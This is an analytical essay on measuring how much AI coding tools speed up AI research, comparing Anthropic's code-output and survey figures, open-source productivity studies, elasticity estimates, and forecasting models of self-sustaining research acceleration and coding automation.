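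These discounts multiply. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a U of about 1.6. Rush finds a doubling of a single researcher's productivity plausible, but objects to concluding so much from one metric. He is also unsure whose output the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past 12 months, so the average could rise if occasional contributors stopped, or fall if sales staff began to write code. Kwa thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

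Other assumptions of his lower the estimate. For example, he assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, U at σ = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa estimates that U is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he thinks it is probably above 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Without access to Anthropic's code, nobody outside the company can measure how much of the increase in code output is useful.

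### Anthropic's survey and its estimate of the pace

Anthropic has published a higher figure for productivity uplift than for the speedup in overall research progress. The fourfold productivity gain mentioned earlier comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. It is the geometric mean of technical staff's estimates of the gain relative to having no AI. In the same document, Anthropic puts the effect on overall progress below a factor of 2. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and says that AI has mostly sped up engineering, not research judgment.

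The earlier conversion to an R&D speedup showed that an uplift of 2.83 is consistent with R&D going less than twice as fast. The fourfold survey result is harder to reconcile with Kwa's model. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was also about 4. Anthropic describes the poll as covering the kinds of projects staff would have worked on regardless, which is closest to uplift on old tasks. In Kwa's model, uplift on old tasks can't exceed 2 even if coding takes no time, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. To reach 4, AI would have to make that other half at least twice as fast.

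Alternatively, many respondents may have been thinking of the work they now do with AI, which is how METR guesses people answer Anthropic's surveys. In Kwa's model with σ = 1, the eightfold rise in code corresponds to an uplift of 1.78 on old tasks, 2.83 in value and 4.5 on new tasks, so a typical answer of 4 would be unsurprising. Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat lower than 4, partly because METR's first trial found that developers overestimate AI's help.

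In an April Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the value uplift from Anthropic's AI was only about 1.55. Individual survey answers can also vary widely. In an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in a reply to the post, 16 people reported gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%.

Anthropic bases its judgment about the pace partly on unpublished internal measures and partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had been rising steadily, but in the period leading up to Mythos Preview it rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where one splits the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Mythos 5 then scored about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic reads this as a one-time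 jump, since a self-reinforcing acceleration should have put Mythos 5 further above the trend.

However, the index lags behind the code records. Anthropic's staff got general access to an early version of Mythos Preview only in late February 2026, so using it could barely have affected the model that the company described in April. More recent system cards report no dramatic change. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for acceleration, and it later found that Fable 5.1's effect on its research was in line with current trends.

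Anthropic's experience also suggests why more code might not bring proportionally more research. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major research contributions. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company, and staff now generate more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

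The company has not concluded from the large gains of assisted staff that the AI could replace them. In a separate survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, only one considered it a substitute for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of becoming one after three months of work on the software around it. Respondents listed weaknesses such as managing a vague week-long task, checking its own results and judging which questions are worth pursuing. Merged code could rise eightfold without the AI improving at any of these.

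## Can data on assisted work reveal the elasticity?

An eightfold rise in code output implies much the same researcher uplift across a wide range of elasticities, but models of AI replacing researchers need the elasticity itself. Two analyses of data on assisted work give conflicting results. Demirer and colleagues fitted an elasticity of 0.25 to the output of open-source developers, while Kwa argues that Anthropic's code output implies at least 0.5.

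### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects, with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete (2022), agents that a developer supervises in real time (2025), and agents that work on a task alone (2025).

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison, because someone who seemed to work without AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They measured each person's output relative to that person's own average before adoption. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

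| Increase in output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | 30% |

The main result, in the last column, is that commits rise by about 180% but releases by only 30%. Each total is the sum of effects estimated on different groups of developers, so it assumes that the gains from successive tools are additive.

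People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the 109% gain from supervised agents, but not most of it.

The release figures are less reliable. They include only developers whose projects had published a release shortly before adoption, about a quarter of the autocomplete group. The results behind the 20% figure for supervised agents also differed widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but by about 1% or less for those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

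### What the estimate of 0.25 holds fixed

Demirer and colleagues fitted their production function to only the autocomplete column. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, so in their model any gain at a later stage must come from the stage below. They took the 228% rise in lines of code as given and calculated how much of it would reach each later stage. The calculation has two unknowns, the elasticity σ and the percentage θ by which a stage's output rises when it receives one percent more input from the stage below. The best fit to the five observed gains was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

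The calculation holds human effort fixed at every stage after writing code and assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage. Demirer and colleagues call their production function "highly stylized" and regard the result as suggestive.

They describe 0.25 as the elasticity between AI and human effort, but in the equations it is the elasticity between the output of one stage, whoever produced it, and the effort that goes into the next. With autocomplete, the developer still writes every line. So 0.25 is closer to a task elasticity. It is not a same-task elasticity, and it applies to the stages of open-source software development rather than AI research.

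The developers were free to change how they spent their time, but the model assumes they didn't. Suppose θ is one half, and AI triples the amount of code while the number of finished files rises by half. If developers put the same effort into assembling files as before, σ is 0.5. If they cut that effort by a quarter because they were busy writing code, the same figures imply a σ of 1. If they raised it by a fifth to cope with the extra code, σ is about 0.27. GitHub's records don't show how many hours people spend on each stage, so the data can't distinguish these cases.

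The estimate also depends heavily on the count of lines, the least reliable of the six measures. Before they adopted autocomplete, developers changed about 42,000 lines a week on average, while the median developer changed about 2,200. Nobody types 42,000 lines a week, so the count must include generated or copied code. The next table repeats the calculation without lines of code, starting from files.

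| Gain from autocomplete | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Fitted from lines of code, σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Fitted from files, σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | 29% | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| Fitted from files, σ = 1, θ = 0.65 | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |

The last two rows fit the observed gains about equally well. The evidence for strong complementarity therefore comes almost entirely from the first step, where a 228% gain in lines becomes a 51% gain in files. If θ could also differ between stages, σ = 1 would fit that step too, with a θ of 0.35 for files.

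### The lower limit from Anthropic's code output

Kwa starts from the extreme case in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and coding then became instant, they could spend twice as long on everything else and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is impossible in this case, so σ must be above zero.

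For low elasticities above zero, an eightfold rise is possible but requires a very large coding speedup. At σ = 0.3, researchers would have to code about 114 times as fast as before while spending only 3.5% of their time on it. At σ = 0.25, they would have to code about 270 times as fast while spending only 1.5% of their time on it. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that the speedup is below 23 and that coding still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies that σ is at least 0.5.

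A reader commenting on the forum version of Kwa's note pointed out that this argument assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, that they have moved their time to wherever it helps research most, and perhaps that they waste no code. If they had spent the same hours on coding as before, code output would have risen by the same factor as coding speed whatever the elasticity σ, and the eightfold rise would be no evidence of its value.

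The limit also weakens quickly if some of the new code is padding or has little use. The previous section discussed two lower figures for the rise in useful code, 4.4-fold after correcting for longer code and 2.5-fold in Rush's view. The table shows the coding speedup each figure would require and the share of time researchers would then spend on coding.

| Rise in useful code | If σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.5 |
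|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 272 times as fast, 1.5% of time | 23 times as fast, 17% of time |
| 4.4-fold | 31 times as fast, 7% of time | 8.7 times as fast, 25% of time |
| 2.5-fold | 6 times as fast, 20% of time | 3.6 times as fast, 34% of time |

In the bottom row, an elasticity of 0.25 meets both of Kwa's conditions. So the lower limit of 0.5 holds only if most of Anthropic's additional code is useful.

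Even if both estimates were right, they could differ because they describe different things. Demirer and colleagues' estimate comes from open-source developers who used autocomplete in 2022, while Kwa's comes from staff at an AI company who used far better agents in 2026. Demirer and colleagues estimate how code combines with later work to make released software. Kwa estimates the elasticity between code and everything else a researcher does, without using any measure of research output. Demirer and colleagues also assume that people's effort at each later stage is fixed, while Kwa assumes that people reallocate their effort perfectly.

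### A company that handed reviews to AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The paper attributes a factor of 1.46 to AI, after comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. It warns that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

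Much more of the gain in code carried through to pull requests here than among the GitHub developers. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, lines of code per developer rose by a factor of about 2.2 and pull requests by a factor of about 1.8. The function fitted to autocomplete predicts only 18% more pull requests from that much extra code. Part of the difference is expected because the company's engineers used agents, which also help with commits and pull requests. The engineers also had a target to meet, but He and colleagues found little sign that they had met it by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

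Review effort was not fixed. The company's pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. AI made up much of the difference. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, with the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment falling from 39% to 21%.

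These figures don't fit a model that counts only human reviewers. The number of merged pull requests rose about 2.9-fold. Even if code and review were perfect substitutes, with three quarters of the weight on code, a 3.1-fold rise in code and a 1.5-fold rise in human review would give only a 2.7-fold rise in output. Automated tools must have done some of the reviewing, or the company must have needed less review per change than it used to do. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality didn't fall sharply, but He and colleagues consider this a coarse measure.

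This response may be common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey and interviews of developers. Only 1% had no experience of AI review, and between 13% and 23%, depending on the use, had AI write review comments on its own. The interviews suggest that a growing number of pull requests may lead teams to adopt AI review. If so, more output at one stage increases effort at the next, and a calculation that holds the later effort fixed will overestimate σ.

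Results can also vary within one company. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A single elasticity for "software development" would average over such differences.

### Release lags, long code and weak demand

Complementarity might explain why the gains shrink on the way to a release, but so might the time it takes to ship software. Demirer and colleagues measured releases no later than 30 weeks after adoption, and in their data the effect on releases builds up gradually. The software company reached its target only in the tenth month, although developers' average gain from adopting AI changed little after the first month. A longer study might find a larger effect on releases, and so a higher σ.

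Counting releases also misses growth in their content. Demirer and colleagues count the projects a developer has recently worked on that publish a release in a given week. If a team still releases monthly but puts twice as many new features into each release, this measure doesn't change. The σ that fits the data would then be too low, even if there were no human bottleneck.

Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that wordier AI code could inflate the counts of lines and files, but not those of commits, pull requests or releases. They argue that this problem can't affect autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. But a developer can accept a suggestion longer than what they would have typed. Accepting longer suggestions would exaggerate the drop from lines to files, on which the estimate of 0.25 mostly depends.

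Demand is the hardest explanation to rule out. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But total use of new apps didn't rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether users had no attention left for them.

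If users' limited attention is the constraint, developers have little reason to publish more, and releases will rise slowly even if AI could do every stage of the work. AI laboratories face this constraint less directly, since a better training method is useful to them whether or not it attracts users. Elasticities estimated from open-source releases could therefore make research look more dependent on people than it is.

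### Why one history fits many elasticities

In principle, a record of how people spend their time can reveal the elasticity between coding and other work. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that it takes three numbers: the coding speedup, g, and the share of time spent on coding before and after AI. If people divide their time well, then

σ = 1 + ln(ratio after ÷ ratio before) ÷ ln g

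where each ratio is the time spent on coding divided by the time spent on everything else. Suppose coding becomes eight times as fast and falls from 50% of the day to 20%. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.25, and σ is 0.33. If coding still takes half the day, σ is 1.

In early 2026, METR surveyed technical workers on how they divide their time between activities and how much they use AI for each. This is the right kind of information for estimating σ, but a single survey can't show how the same people worked before AI. Kwa points out that Anthropic could narrow the range for σ by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

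Even perfect records of time would not reveal the elasticity if the work itself had changed. Suppose coding becomes four times as fast and still takes half the day. The formula gives a σ of 1. But research may also have come to depend more on code, for example because laboratories now run more automated experiments. The same record would fit a σ of 0.5 if the weight of code relative to other work had risen fourfold, and a σ of 2 if it had halved. Data on the total amount of research would not determine which σ is right, because an unseen change in researchers' general productivity could account for any total.

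Economists face the same problem with capital and labour. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that a history of output, inputs and marginal products (the output that one more unit of each input would add) can't by itself identify the elasticity. Technical change may have raised the productivity of one input relative to the other during the same period, and many combinations of elasticity and technical change produce the same history.

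*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) describes how much estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour have depended on assumptions about technology. For the United States, a 1976 study that assumed technical change favoured neither capital nor labour found an elasticity of 1. Later studies that allowed it to favour one of them found values from 0.5 to 0.9. Both estimates from AI-assisted work also rest on a strong assumption about technology. Kwa assumes that AI has changed only the speed of coding, and Demirer and colleagues assume that autocomplete changed nothing after the first stage.

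To estimate the elasticity, researchers need the relative price of the inputs to change for a reason unrelated to the change in technology. An experimenter could create such a change by randomly giving some people better or cheaper coding AI than others for several months. Both groups would be doing the same kind of research in the same period, so a difference in how they spend their time would show how they respond to faster coding. METR's trials randomised single programming issues instead of people, so they couldn't show whether someone with faster tools moves hours from coding to other work. Cunningham suggests a cheaper test, which is to add a delay to each task, such as a minute of puzzles, and see which tasks people drop.

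An elasticity measured on individuals may still be too low for a whole organisation. Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity between capital and labour of about 0.5 within the average American factory in 1987, but 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. When wages rise, each factory replaces some workers with machines, and factories that already use more machines also win customers from the others. An AI laboratory could similarly move people and money towards projects that need more code when code becomes cheaper to produce, and a trial that keeps everyone on their current project would not measure this shift.

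### What free coding would add

Without better evidence on σ, estimates that agree about current AI give very different answers about replacement. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time before AI, so β is 0.5, and AI then does all of it for free. As in Tadepalli's model, output can then rise by a factor of at most

(1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

when σ is below 1. The table compares this ceiling with the uplift that Kwa calculates from an eightfold rise in code.

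| Task elasticity (σ) | Uplift with eight times the code | Ceiling with free coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.83 | unlimited |

The uplift figures differ by about a tenth, too little for any survey or trial to detect. But at σ = 0.3, researchers already have almost all the gains that unlimited coding could give them, while at σ = 0.7 their output could still more than triple.

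If Kwa's lower limit is right, it rules out much of Tadepalli's range for the task elasticity. But it would not bring modellers much closer to agreement, because the remaining values allow ceilings from 4 to about 60 when half the tasks are automated. Tadepalli's elasticity also applies between all research tasks, and two kinds of non-coding work could complement each other much more strongly than coding complements everything else.

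The elasticity may also change as coding gets faster. Cunningham compares AI to a technology that turns lead into gold. If gold became slightly cheaper, people would barely change what they buy, but if it became cheap enough they would start making ordinary objects out of it, so an elasticity measured at today's price would be too low. A measured elasticity could also be too high. Suppose σ is 1 until coding is eight times as fast, and 0.3 after that because researchers have run out of useful things to code. Anyone measuring σ before that point would conclude that the gain from instant coding has no ceiling, when the true ceiling is about 7.6.

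Demirer and colleagues hold effort fixed and calculate a ceiling of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1)). When θ and σ are both 0.5, that ceiling is 2, compared with 4 if people can move their time from coding to the remaining work. When θ equals β, the two ceilings differ by a factor of 1/(1 − β) whatever the elasticity, because people who stop coding can spend that many times as long on the remaining work.

With the values fitted to autocomplete, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, roughly the gain autocomplete had already achieved. Supervised agents then raised releases by 20%. They could exceed that limit because they also helped with commits and pull requests, which were treated in the calculation as entirely human work.

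## What happens when uplift figures are put into models of AI-driven research?

Some forecasters already use data on assisted work, despite lacking a good estimate of the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues use a reported uplift to judge how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extrapolates uplift to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding. Neither Tadepalli's calibration nor the simulation by Davidson and Houlden at the research organisation Forethought includes an uplift figure.

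### A loop with three links

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

All three terms are elasticities of output. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by one percent. Research effort combines researchers, AI workers and compute for experiments into a single total. Algorithms have improved by one percent if a model needs one percent less training compute to reach the same capability.

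Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. In their formula, capability is e raised to the power of the index, so the second term is roughly the proportional rise in research effort per index point.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third term at 6.5, because a tenfold rise in training compute has come with a gain of about 15 points, and they assume that better algorithms work like extra compute. They have "almost no evidence" for the second term, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15%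 more productive.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of algorithmic progress that is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, that estimate would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7.3%. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

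### From a fourfold uplift to 9% per point

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speedup at the start, and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey as the uplift at the end. The average response is then

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives the strength of the whole loop, 0.56. Each one percent improvement in algorithms would lead to enough extra research for a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on until the gains died away. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise 11.7-fold over the 16 points.

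Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gain to Opus 4.8. With Kwa's estimate of 2.83, the response falls to 6.5%.

Both figures describe people's productivity, but the formula needs the change in all research effort, including compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues mention this difference but do not correct for it. Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 gives a rough correction.

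| Uplift after 16 points | Response if uplift equals research effort | Response with a labour exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 2.83 | 6.5% | 3.6% |

With the exponent, uplift would have to reach about 88 over the 16 points to meet the threshold.

The starting value is also uncertain. If the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial had applied at Anthropic, uplift would have started at 0.84, and a rise to 4 would mean growth of 9.8% per point. Respondents to METR's survey recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 in March 2025, and starting there gives growth of 7% per point.

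### An average over 16 points is not the current slope

The threshold applies to the effect of the next point, which may be much larger than the average effect of the last 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow with capability, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift by assuming that uplift minus 1, the gain over unaided work, grows exponentially. The next table applies such a curve to the same 16 points to suggest how large the difference could be.

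| Uplift at the start | Uplift at the end | Average response per point | Response at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4 | 8.4% | 19.2% |
| 1.3 | 4 | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| 1.05 | 2.83 | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| 1.3 | 2.83 | 4.9% | 7.3% |

In the first row, the average is well below 15%, but the final response is above it. A lower starting value barely changes the average but makes the curve much steeper at the end, so the estimate of the current response depends heavily on how useful AI was in early 2025, which nobody measured at Anthropic. Applying the labour exponent lowers the final responses to between 4% and 11%. The argument that the loop is still below the threshold therefore depends more on the role of compute in research than on the average of 9%.

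Newer evidence suggests a stronger effect than most forecasters expected. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

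Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold differs from the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the pace of progress can double even if the loop can't sustain itself. If staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.56, the pace would rise 2.3-fold, but progress would still slow down if staff and compute stopped growing.

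Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which they stress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's conversions for compute and training runs, a 1.7-fold acceleration would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each index point has recently added more uplift than the one before, which would make any long-run average too low.

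### The same parameter from a laboratory's spending

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second route to the unknown term that needs no survey. They write a laboratory's AI labour as C^γ·K, where C is capability, K is the compute that runs AI workers, and γ sets how much a better AI is worth compared with more copies of it. The response of research effort to capability is then

γ·S_K

where S_K is the share of research spending that goes on running AI. The formula assumes that the laboratory spends its money well. If a dollar of AI labour added more research than a dollar of salary, the laboratory would move money from one to the other until the two were equal. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research rises when the laboratory uses one percent more of it.

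Cunningham and colleagues infer a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 study of the trade-off between using compute to train models and using it to run them. At those values, one more index point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies of the AI. If γ is 0.3, the laboratory must spend 51% of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, it would have to spend 103%, so it can't reach the threshold.

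No laboratory publishes S_K, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. A share of 10% would give a response of 1.5% to 3% per point. The share would have to be between 29% and 58% to match the 9% from the survey.

Exaggerated survey answers could explain part of this gap, but the two routes also measure different effects. Uplift compares having AI with having none, while a share of spending reflects the value of a little more AI. Suppose a researcher has no time to check any more of an agent's work. Another copy of the agent would not help, so the company spends little on AI labour, even though the researcher would be far slower without the agent. A more reliable model could help this researcher a great deal by needing fewer checks. The formula would miss that gain because it treats a better model as equivalent to more copies, so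 it suits AI that works alone better than AI that assists people.

S_K will also change as AI replaces people. In the earlier example of Tadepalli's model, the laboratory has 100 researchers and AI labour equal to 300 more, with a task elasticity of 0.5. The next table shows the share of the laboratory's spending that would go to AI if it matched AI's value to the laboratory. The table leaves out compute for experiments.

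| Automated share of tasks | Share of spending on AI (S_K) | Response per point if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 22.5% |

This laboratory would cross the 15% threshold when AI could do about 64% of the tasks. A calibration made when AI could do a quarter of them would put the response at about a fourteenth of the required level, even though γ is the same at both points.

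Spending on experiments makes the condition harder to meet. If experiments take 45% of the budget, as Greenblatt's exponents would imply, meeting it requires AI to account for 93% of spending on human and AI labour, even with γ at 0.3. However, γ·S_K leaves out the gain from a better model doing tasks that no number of weaker copies could do. In the earlier example with AI labour equal to 3,000 researchers, raising the automated share from 50% to 75% more than triples research without adding AI labour.

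Data from OpenAI suggest how quickly the spending can shift. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning running AI models to write code, had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Suppose it went from 0.1% to 10%, and that compute makes up two thirds of research spending. S_K would then have risen from 0.07% to 6.7%, and the response with a γ of 0.3 from 0.02% to 2% per point. That is still far below 15%, but a model calibrated six months earlier would have understated the response by a factor of 100.

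The OpenAI figure doesn't distinguish AI replacing researchers from AI assisting them, since people may direct and check much of the code this compute produces. Cunningham and colleagues still conclude from it that research inputs are now growing much faster than the threefold rate in their calibration. They keep the old rate because they don't know the spending shares and their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

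### Tadepalli's calibration without uplift

Tadepalli instead estimates how fast AI becomes able to do research tasks alone. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The automated share is the fraction of all working hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

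The distribution of hours comes from 96 tasks that people completed for METR. Above four hours, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). With the estimated k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining human work. The fit is uncertain because only 15 tasks are longer than four hours, and Tadepalli's lowest and highest values of k would change the automated share to 30% or 73%.

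The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software, which is the relevant share because the question is what would happen with compute fixed. The rest of the calibration compares improvements in AI with the growth in research staff that produced them. A ratio above 1 means the improvement is fast enough to sustain an acceleration. The ratio is 3.45 for the shrinking human-only share. For efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, it is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

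Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. The condition on the human-only share held in 85% of them, the condition on efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are partly based on judgment and the data are old and noisy.

The task elasticity, σ, explains little of the variance in the outcome because it affects only the condition on the human-only share. Even if σ were zero, the ratio for that share would be 1.35 with the other inputs at their central values. A higher σ would raise that ratio further but would not change the ratio for efficiency, which is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the variance. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress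 produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Time horizons measure AI working alone more directly than uplift does, but they do not give a believable figure for the share of research that is automated. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that a system with a 16-hour horizon could do 88% of research work. If people handed over all of that work and AI slowed none of the rest, they would be at least 8.3 times as fast at their old tasks. None of the estimates for Anthropic is that high. Unlike much of research, METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. The horizon also marks tasks that AI completes only half the time, so someone would still have to find the failures. Tadepalli uses only the rate of growth, which is the same at an 80% success rate as at 50%. The calibration therefore assumes that the work left to people shrinks as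 fast in real research as it does in METR's tasks.

Uplift also affects the result indirectly, because Tadepalli measures research input by headcount and assumes that AI contributed little to it during the period. If AI was already making staff more productive, research input grew faster than headcount and both ratios are too high. A gain of about 20% in researchers' productivity over three years would lower the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 1, and a gain of 50% would lower it to about 0.92. Small uplifts that hardly matter in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation could therefore change the answer here.

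Even if both conditions held, a shortage of compute for experiments, which the model leaves out, could still hold research back. The model also can't describe research after full automation, because it assumes people always do some of the work.

### How forecasts get from assistance to full automation

The AI Futures Project used to forecast the automation of coding from time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon is needed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single assumption about how the horizon grows could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range.

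In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted uplift as their preferred method and used it to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, defined as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simple version of the method, Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now doubles coding speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months.

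The result is sensitive to the value used for today's uplift. The same calculation gives 13 months if uplift starts at 4, as in Anthropic's survey. It gives 44 months with a starting value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound because of METR's second trial.

Kokotajlo bases the growth rate partly on Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He argues that exaggeration by staff matters little unless it has increased over time. This is true if they exaggerate the gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. But if they overstate the whole uplift by 20% in both surveys, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.33. In that case the gain doubled almost six times rather than 3.6 times, and the extrapolation is much too slow. The surveys also covered different people, since the first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users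 of Claude Code and the second is an average over technical staff.

It is harder to say whether any uplift figure can mark the point at which people become unnecessary. A reader of the forecast objected that if AI only multiplies the output of human coders, it produces nothing without them, however large the multiplier. In the earlier example, AI triples a developer's output. If AI could produce two thirds of that output alone, the company would already rather lose the developer than the AI, but if the developer must review everything, the company would rather keep the developer at any uplift. The same problem arises when tasks are complementary. With a task elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour could raise coding output twentyfold even if AI can do only 78% of the tasks, but the company would still need engineers for the other 22%.

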